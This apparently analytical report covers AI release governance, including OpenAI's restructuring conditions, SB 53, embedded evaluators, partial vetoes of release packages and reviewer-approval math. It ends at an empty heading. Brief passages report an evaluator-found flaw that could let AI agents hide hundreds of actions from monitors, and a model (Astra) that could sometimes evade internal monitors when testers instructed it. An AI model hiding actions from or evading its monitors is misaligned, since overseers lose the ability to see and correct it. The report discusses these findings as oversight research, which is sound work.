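In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company but appoints its directors. Two state attorneys general could have challenged the change, and each obtained conditions in return for not objecting. Delaware's attorney general was involved because she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity.

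The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions, and the California Attorney General (2025) set similar ones in a signed memorandum. Both give the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The California memorandum adds that the company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

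These conditions give the committee more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, which gives the board the power to reverse a release decision. As the memorandum is worded, the committee can stop a release without asking the full board. The Foundation can still change the committee's authority, but it must notify the California Attorney General before any material change.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more data had held up others. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found his testimony encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why. It also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time directors,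 so they depend on the company's management to tell them what needs their attention.

The committee's independence is also limited. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had about a month left to appoint a second. Directors on both boards have to stop considering investors' interests whenever a safety question comes up. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it's full of holes* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

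Neither attorney general received a veto over releases. A state that thinks the committee has failed would have to go to court, as California did on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit names both the Foundation and the company and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A court order could constrain the company more than the fines, but it would come long after the decisions in question.

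#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies a similar approach to every large frontier developer, meaning one that trains a model with at least 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. Kodama and Chen explain that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in this group.

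The law also helps safety staff get information past their managers. The developer must let employees who assess or manage risk report serious dangers anonymously to the company, and must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation. It may not retaliate against these employees for going to the state attorney general or federal authorities. About every three months, it must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Officials would learn more about Heron through these duties than from its public release, but the duties do not let them stop the company from using Heron internally or releasing it.

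*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. It also requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. That evidence can later support better rules.

Each company writes the promises that it can be fined for breaking. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The new framework lacks the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold, applies largely to external deployment, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. A company that makes an ambitious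 promise in its binding framework takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids, so the law could reward modest promises unless the state sets a minimum.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of checks, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the team and the auditor.

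This is close to Schuett's model, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit. An outsider may find it easier to criticise the company but will know less about where to look. Crowell & Moring writes that the board committee will oversee the auditor's work and receive reports, while Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee will enforce fixes. Neither law firm's summary mentions a power to stop a release.

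In December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. If a company hired its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor would have only a month to work before that meeting.

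Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but Baker Botts notes that they have no formal enforcement mechanism. The Accord suggests only that turning them into law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards together could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company might therefore face less legal risk if it adopts a strict standard by itself than if it agrees on one with its rivals.

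### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The passages thezvi quotes from the announcements show that the organisations' tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Access | Publication |
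|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, code, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at several stages, with training and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
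| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety-case documents | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear in a model's inner workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

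Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions in the reports, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

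These rights improve on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Such disclosure helps readers, who can discount a conclusion if they know that something is missing.

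#### The gap between the pledge and the pilot

Critics compare the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would have to do so with the managers' knowledge.

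Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October. METR argued then that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

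OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were justified, but even justified ones could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

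OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors will get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason for some limits.

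The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the pledge. The assessors can speak only to approved staff and cannot read the company's messages, limits that would make it hard for an employee to do an ordinary job there. However, the access is useful for the questions the assessors have agreed to study. Apollo can query unfinished versions of a model and read its reasoning during training, which it could not do from outside. The larger omission, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator with that task could have asked, for instance, whether the advisers saw the final test results before a release.

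None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a deployment. Transluce may come closest to the approval process, because it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions, but it would not take part in those decisions.

### Whether outside review helps or replaces safety staff

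Supporters of outside review expect it to strengthen a company's safety staff. A safety adviser who warns of gaps in the monitoring may sound overcautious to a chief executive, but the warning is harder to dismiss when METR has reached the same conclusion. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. This gave staff who wanted better monitoring a detailed list of faults from people whose promotions did not depend on the company. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, though they had not verified this.

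Company staff also help outside reviewers. Von Arx argues that evaluators discover what they have overlooked by interviewing employees. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. A small visiting team like this cannot replace a safety department and may need one to tell it where to look.

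The opposing claim is that a company can use outsiders as a reason to give its own safety staff less responsibility. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes an apparent example, in which OpenAI announced funding for outside safety researchers hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. But OpenAI had disbanded both teams in 2024, well before the fellowship, and the fellows will do research rather than review releases. The timing may show an interest in good publicity, but it doesn't show that outsiders took over the teams' work.

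Goodfire's role is a better example of how the boundary between company teams and outside reviewers could become unclear. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares this to contract work. The help may well be valuable, but if OpenAI came to depend on it, the company might hire fewer people of its own for the task, and Goodfire would find it harder to criticise work it had helped to do.

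Outside review could also weaken safety staff's influence, even if none of them lose their jobs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the compromises METR made in assessing several companies. METR offered them a "silent exit option" and contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that was not central to its conclusions. These choices are understandable in a voluntary pilot, because a company that expects harsh treatment may not take part. But when a safety adviser objects, a product manager could point to the mild public report, even if the evaluators privately shared some of the adviser's doubts.

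Nobody has yet compared companies with and without embedded evaluators, so it is unclear which effect is larger. The outcome probably depends on how the company uses the two opinions. If an outside approval can override an internal objection, management has a reason to look for lenient evaluators and stop listening to its staff. If an objection from either side is enough to send the decision to the board, the evaluators add a check without removing one. The directors should also receive both opinions in full and know which tests each side ran, since two approvals based on the same test results provide less assurance than two based on separate tests.

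## Whether part of a negotiated release package can be rejected

Heron's safety advisers, an outside evaluator and a regulator may all accept most of its release package, including the public release and the pathogen filter, but object to giving some biologists a version without the filter. If they can only approve or reject the whole package, they must either accept the unfiltered version or keep Heron from everyone. If they can reject only the unfiltered version, the developer may have to release Heron on terms it never proposed.

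### Four ways to respond to an unwanted item

Approvers who object to the biologists' version can strike it, and the rest of the package takes effect. Heron then goes on sale on Monday with its filter, without another vote. Approvers can also approve the package on conditions, for example that the developer first inspects each biologist's laboratory. They can return the package for revision, in which case nothing takes effect until the developer writes new terms and the approvers vote on them. Or they can reject the whole package, without promising that any change would win their approval.

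Approvers have to specify in each condition what happens if the developer misses it. If nobody has inspected the laboratories by Monday, either the whole release waits or only the biologists' version does. Some conditions continue after release, such as a duty to log every request to the unfiltered version. The approvers then need someone to check the logs and a way to withdraw access if the developer stops keeping them.

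Striking items gives approvers the most control, because they alone set the final terms. But a package of ten items has 1,024 possible versions, and the evaluation staff may have tested only the one that the developer proposed. Removing an item usually makes a model less dangerous, but if the item is a safeguard or a tool that the model uses to check its answers, the approvers may release a version that nobody has examined. Returning the package for revision avoids this problem but takes longer.

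### When OpenAI's leadership accepts part of a recommendation

OpenAI's leadership can also choose to accept only some of its advisers' recommendations. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds Heron's safeguards inadequate and recommends a stronger filter, identity checks for every customer and no code execution for the first month. The chief executive accepts the filter and the checks but allows code execution from the start.

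The Preparedness Framework has no rule for this case. Its introduction gives leadership the power to "approve or reject" the group's recommendations, which on a strict reading allows only two answers. The appendix on decision-making gives leadership "all final decisions", which is broad enough to cover accepting two changes out of three. The broad reading is more plausible, because a chief executive who may reject all three changes and release Heron anyway can hardly be barred from accepting two of them.

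The gap still matters because the group has judged only that the three changes together would make Heron safe enough. It hasn't judged whether two of them would be enough. The framework requires a new review after some changes of terms, but that rule may not help, because it concerns existing models and Heron is not yet on the market. The advisory group could argue that the altered package needs a new review anyway, but leadership can act without the group. Staff would have some chance of noticing, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation and compare that with what the company released.

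OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a rule on conditions. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce it. Drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, the company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning would fail. That record should include the chief executive's reason for keeping code execution.

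A short clause in the Preparedness Framework would close the gap by letting leadership adopt part of a recommendation only after the advisory group had stated in writing whether that part was enough. The chief executive could still overrule the group, but could no longer claim to have followed its advice. OpenAI could add the clause in the revision it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

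### A package of three items

A simplified package for Heron shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of rule. The invented numbers below are what each item is worth to each party. Not releasing is worth 0 to everyone.

| Item | Developer | Safety team | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Safeguards | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Unrestricted tool access | 2 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

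The developer profits from the release and from tool access but has to pay for the safeguards. The safeguards include monitoring of Heron's internal use, so the safety team and the regulator value them even if the public never gets the model. A combination's value to a party is the sum of that party's numbers for the items in it.

| What takes effect | Developer | Safety team | Regulator | Total |
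|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole package | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Release and safeguards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Safeguards and tool access | −1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Safeguards alone | −3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the release needs the consent of both the safety team and the regulator. In a yes-or-no vote, they accept the whole package because gaining 0.2 each is better than nothing. Without tool access, the total gain would rise from 5.4 to 6, and both approvers would be much better off. The total weights everyone's gains equally. Giving the approvers' gains more weight than the developer's would make the case for dropping tool access even stronger.

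Suppose instead that the approvers can strike any item, and that the safeguards stay binding whatever else they strike. They remove tool access and the general release, since both make them worse off. They keep the safeguards, which are worth 3 and 2 to them, and the developer is left at −3. A developer that foresees this never submits the package, so all three parties end up with 0. The approvers therefore lose even the 0.2 they would have had from a plain vote, although the power to strike items looked good for safety.

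The result improves if the developer may withdraw the package after seeing what the approvers have struck. Short-sighted approvers still strike both items, the developer withdraws, and everyone gets 0. Far-sighted approvers anticipate that the developer would withdraw if left with the safeguards alone or with the safeguards and tool access, but would accept the release with safeguards for a gain of 3. They therefore strike only tool access. The developer might threaten to withdraw anyway, but it would then give up the gain of 3. That could make sense only if it expected to face the same approvers again and wanted a reputation for stubbornness.

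Striking an item does not always raise the total. If tool access were worth 4 to the developer instead of 2, the whole package would total 7.4. The approvers would still strike tool access, reducing the total to 6, because the loss would fall on the developer. Attaching a condition to an item might give a higher total than striking it. Suppose that making users confirm each risky action changed the original value of tool access to (1.5, −0.3, −0.1). The package would then give (4.5, 1.7, 0.9), a total of 7.1. The approvers would still gain slightly more by striking tool access, so the rules should require them to explain why no condition would be enough.

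### The power of a take-it-or-leave-it offer

The developer has an advantage in the yes-or-no vote because it alone writes the proposal. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this advantage in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official proposes a public budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect.

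Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is 80, she will accept any budget up to 120, which is as far from her ideal as 80 is. If the fallback is 40, she will accept up to 160. In general, if her ideal is *v* and the fallback is a lower amount *q*, she will accept up to 2*v* − *q*, and an official who wants the largest possible budget will propose that amount. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the larger the budget the official can get. If the fallback is 100, the official can't get any more than that, because the voter already has what she wants.

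In Heron's case, the fallback is no release. The developer chooses the package it likes best among those worth at least 0 to both approvers. That package is worth 0.2 to each approver and 5 to the developer. If the safety team valued no release at 0.5, the whole package would fail and the developer would have to give up tool access.

Competition can worsen the fallback. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally capable model without safeguards, and the approvers believe that holding Heron back would leave them at −2 because the rival would take Heron's customers. Although neither side has changed its view of any item, the approvers would now accept a general release of Heron without safeguards, at −1 each. The developer would offer that release because it values it at 6 and the original package at only 5.

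This power depends on the offer being final. If the approvers can reject the package and expect a new one soon, they lose little by doing so, since each has 0.2 at risk while the developer has 5. They should therefore hold out for a better package unless they think the developer will give up or a long delay would itself do harm.

### Line-item vetoes and trade agreements

American government has tried both methods. Most state governors have a line-item veto, which lets them strike individual items from a spending bill and sign the rest. It is meant to counter the tactic in Romer and Rosenthal's model, where legislators attach a wasteful project to a budget that the governor needs to sign. Congress gave the president a similar power in 1996. The Supreme Court struck it down two years later in *Clinton v. City of New York* because it let the president alone change the text of a law that Congress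 had passed.

A power to strike can also produce terms that nobody negotiated. In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature passed a budget with a yearly increase, meant to last two years, in the money that school districts may raise. Governor Tony Evers deleted a few words and digits, and the increase now runs until 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2025. An approver who could edit Heron's package this freely might remove the words "for vetted customers" and leave the function in the package without that limit.

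Congress has used the opposite rule for trade agreements. Under a procedure it first adopted in 1974 and last let lapse in 2021, it voted yes or no on an agreement and could not amend it. Another country may lower its tariffs on American wheat only because the United States has agreed to lower its tariffs on steel. If Congress could keep the wheat tariff cut and strike the steel one, few governments would make their best offer. Congress instead reduced the president's advantage as proposer by setting goals for the negotiators in advance and requiring them to consult it during the talks.

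The difference between the two rules makes sense if the items in a budget are mostly independent and the items in a trade agreement are not. A state can build a bridge without building a museum, but removing one country's tariff cut from a trade agreement leaves a one-sided deal that neither country agreed to. Heron's package contains both kinds of item. The developer accepted burdensome safeguards in return for a release, as in a trade agreement, while tool access is more like a project added to a budget.

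### A rule for linked items

The three-item example shows why approvers might want the power to strike parts of a package and why the developer might fear it. A good rule should let approvers remove tool access, but it should not let them refuse the release and still keep the safeguards. It should also never leave a capability in place without the safeguard it relies on.

Two items should count as linked when the safety evidence for one depends on the other. For instance, if a privacy regulator rejects the monitoring of Heron's tool use, tool access must be removed too, because the testers judged tool access safe only with monitoring. If approvers reject a capability, the safeguards that the developer offered only for that capability lapse. Approvers who want monitoring of Heron's internal use should demand it when they approve that use. Approvers can reject any unlinked item by itself, and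 the developer can then withdraw the package.

Under this rule, refusing the general release means rejecting the whole package, since tool access is useless without customers and the developer offered the safeguards in return for the release. Even short-sighted approvers would then see that striking the release gains them nothing, so they would strike tool access and reach the outcome worth (3, 2, 1) without having to predict what the developer will do. A commercial connection doesn't count as a link. The developer may well be correct if it says that Heron would be unprofitable without tool access, but its right to withdraw already protects it.

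One objection is that developers will link everything and so regain all the power of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the product team merges the release and tool access into one item, "Heron with tools", worth (8, −2.8, −1.8). The approvers can no longer remove the tools alone. If they strike the merged item, the safeguards lapse and everyone gets 0, so they accept the whole package, which gives them 0.2 each.

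For this reason, the approver should decide whether items are linked, and the developer should have to prove any link it claims. A developer could still test Heron only with its tools on, then truthfully say there is no evidence about the version without them. The approver can prevent this by asking early for tests with each major capability switched off. If the product's tools can't be switched off, the approver can return the package, which burdens the developer far more than the approver.

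Some links between parts of a package are genuine, however. A model that looks up drug doses on the internet may give wrong ones from memory, so removing its internet access could make it more dangerous. Links among safeguards are especially common. OpenAI describes its protections as layers that back each other up, and judges whether the combination is sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Such a developer could truthfully claim that nearly all its safeguards are linked, and approvers should hesitate to remove any one of them. Capabilities rarely make each other safer, so approvers should be more suspicious of a claim that two capabilities must stay together.

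### Split releases of Astra, Fable and Mythos

A developer can reduce the need for partial rejection by splitting a release itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme and within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing code to prove that a security flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers could use Astra for such work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue tier.

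The result looks like a general release with the strongest hacking functions removed. Public accounts do not show whether an adviser objected to a wider release or the product team planned the split from the start. Either way, OpenAI could sell Astra to ordinary customers without first deciding who should have its most dangerous abilities.

The standard version of Astra still has those abilities, though, and the restriction depends on training it to refuse and on software that monitors for misuse. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch the rest, but an approver who rejects one of such a model's functions is relying on safeguards to block it and should ask for evidence that they work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range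 of risky requests from people whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra's outside customers for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, and says this takes significant computing power. Under the rule for linked items, if the product team later wanted to drop the monitoring to save money, it would have to drop tool access too. Approvers would also need to consider that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. However, OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so there may be less for the monitoring to catch.

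Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a limited group as Mythos 5. In effect, Mythos replaces some of the model's safeguards with checks on its users. Under the linking rule, rejecting those checks would also mean rejecting Mythos, but Fable would remain available. The US government also treated the two versions separately when it restored vetted users' access to Mythos before lifting the rest of its June directive.

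The separate names let approvers refuse Mythos and accept Fable without editing either package. An approval of "Astra" leaves more room for argument about which version it covers. But Mythos and Fable are built on one model, so they are not fully independent. Users who defeat Fable's safeguards have something close to Mythos without the identity checks, so evidence that users can do this should reopen the approval of Fable.

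OpenAI later made a similar separation. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as simulated break-ins. OpenAI's researchers had used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A reviewer could refuse to let more customers use GPT-6 Cyber without affecting the people who use Astra to write reports.

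### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

Splitting a release also allows compromises between keeping an item and striking it. If half of Heron's customers got tool access in the three-item example, the average result would be (4, 1.1, 0.6). *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find such compromises when every party has a veto and answers only yes or no.

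Choo and colleagues call a mixture of options a lottery. For example, a developer might send 90 per cent of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a safer one. Each party privately scores every option between 0 and 1 and has a minimum acceptable score. It accepts a mixture if the average score, weighted by each option's share, reaches that minimum. They give an example with three parties and three options.

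| Party | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Every option fails by itself because party 2 rejects option 1, party 3 rejects option 2, and party 1 rejects option 3. But all three accept a mixture of 25 per cent option 1, 60 per cent option 2 and 15 per cent option 3. Party 1, for example, scores the mixture at 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, just above its minimum of 0.6.

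Someone who can't see these numbers can still find such a mixture by asking questions. Party 3 rejects option 2 and accepts option 3, so its answer must change from no to yes somewhere between them. The questioner offers an even mixture of the two, then moves towards option 2 after each yes and towards option 3 after each no. The answer changes when option 3's share is one-eighth. A few such turning points are enough to work out every mixture party 3 would accept.

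In one of the paper's methods, the questioner proposes a mixture, asks each party in turn whether it accepts, and studies a party closely only when that party objects. The questioner then proposes a new mixture that satisfies every party studied so far. Starting with the party most likely to object usually reduces the number of questions. The process ends when everyone accepts or when no mixture could satisfy the parties already studied.

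A proof that no mixture exists is also useful, because it shows that further negotiation over the same options is pointless. For example, if there are two options and two parties each insist on at least 60 per cent for a different one, the shares would have to add up to 120 per cent. Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should then change the options, perhaps by adding a safeguard. The method can also identify a small group of parties whose demands conflict. With three options, that group never needs more than three members, even among a hundred parties.

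The method suits ordinary trade-offs, such as speed against accuracy, much better than catastrophic risks. Suppose an option works perfectly 99 times in 100 and otherwise causes a catastrophe, and a party scores these outcomes at 1 and 0. The average is 0.99, far above every minimum in the example. A party could set its minimum very close to 1, but it would then have to distinguish tiny probabilities. The target in Heron's safety case is a yearly risk below one in ten million, and no reviewer can reliably accept that risk and reject a risk of two in ten million. Choo and colleagues leave unreliable answers to future work and also set aside strategic ones, such as a no from a party that finds the mixture acceptable but hopes for a better offer.

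Mixing also does little to stop an attacker who can try again. If the developer sends 90 per cent of requests at random to the riskier model, someone who submits the same request twice has a 99 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. If the developer draws lots only once, to decide whether to publish Heron's weights, an approver who accepted a small chance of publication may have to live with the outcome it would have vetoed, because no later draw can reverse publication.

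An approver can rule out such an outcome within the model by scoring every tolerable option at 1 and every intolerable one at 0, then setting its minimum at 1. It will reject any mixture that contains an intolerable option, however small its share. For catastrophic risks, the developer would do better to remove the intolerable options before asking anyone about mixtures, so that the parties bargain only over the rest.

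## How many approvals to require

In the three-item example, either the safety team or the regulator could block Heron on its own. The developer could give a third party the same power, or let a majority of reviewers decide. Either change would affect how often reviewers release an unsafe model and how often they hold back a safe one.

### What a second approval does

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of screening projects when reviewers make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, a project needs only one acceptance, so one that is rejected can go to another reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking partly of whole economies. In a market, a second firm may take up an idea that the first turned down, but if a single state bureau decides, an idea it rejects stays unused. They found that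 a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy and also more bad ones, so which is better depends on whether rejecting good projects or accepting bad ones does more harm.

Suppose each of Heron's reviewers approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and that their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both approve, a safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If one approval is enough, a model is rejected only when both refuse it, so a safe model passes with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

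*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees in which at least *k* of *n* members must approve. If each member approves with probability *p*, the committee's pass rate is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. When two of three members must approve, the pass rate is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972 for a safe model (*p* = 0.9) and 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 for an unsafe one (*p* = 0.2).

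The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Rule | Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 90 | 20 |
| Both of two | 0.81 | 0.04 | 171 | 4 |
| Either of two | 0.99 | 0.36 | 9 | 36 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 25 | 10 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.008 | 244 | 1 |

Adding a second reviewer with a veto prevents 16 bad releases but blocks 81 more safe models. This is worthwhile if a bad release is more than 81 ÷ 16, or about 5, times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe model. A third reviewer is worthwhile only if it is more than about 23 times as bad, and a fourth only if it is more than about 103 times as bad. The threshold rises 4.5-fold each time because a reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, so the ratio of safe to unsafe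 models reaching the next reviewer grows by the same factor.

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers leads to fewer bad releases and fewer wrong refusals than relying on a single reviewer. It is also better than requiring approval from both of two reviewers, unless a bad release is more than about 23 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. With five reviewers, requiring all five to approve is better than requiring four only if a bad release is more than about 460 times as harmful. A developer that wants more protection should therefore consider adding a reviewer without giving every reviewer a veto.

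These break-even points depend heavily on what share of models are unsafe, which nobody knows. If only 1 per cent are unsafe, a second veto is worth adding when a bad release does more than about 56 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If half are unsafe, it is worth adding even when a bad release does somewhat less harm than a wrong refusal. Sah and Stiglitz concluded more generally that the worse the projects a committee faces, the more of its members should have to agree. This supports requiring more approvals for a model that has crossed a danger threshold than for a routine update. The harm from a bad release is also an average. Many models above the risk limit may never cause a disaster, while one might cause an enormous one, so two careful people could estimate the ratio of harms at 20 and at 20,000.

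A company can turn its hierarchy into a polyarchy without meaning to. If the product team may take a refused package to a second committee, and that committee can approve it alone, an unsafe model's chance of release rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The AI industry also works like a polyarchy. Suppose five developers each build a model with the same hidden danger and each relies on one reviewer. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If every developer requires two reviewers to approve, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, still far above each developer's own risk of 4 per cent.

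### Shared evidence and delay

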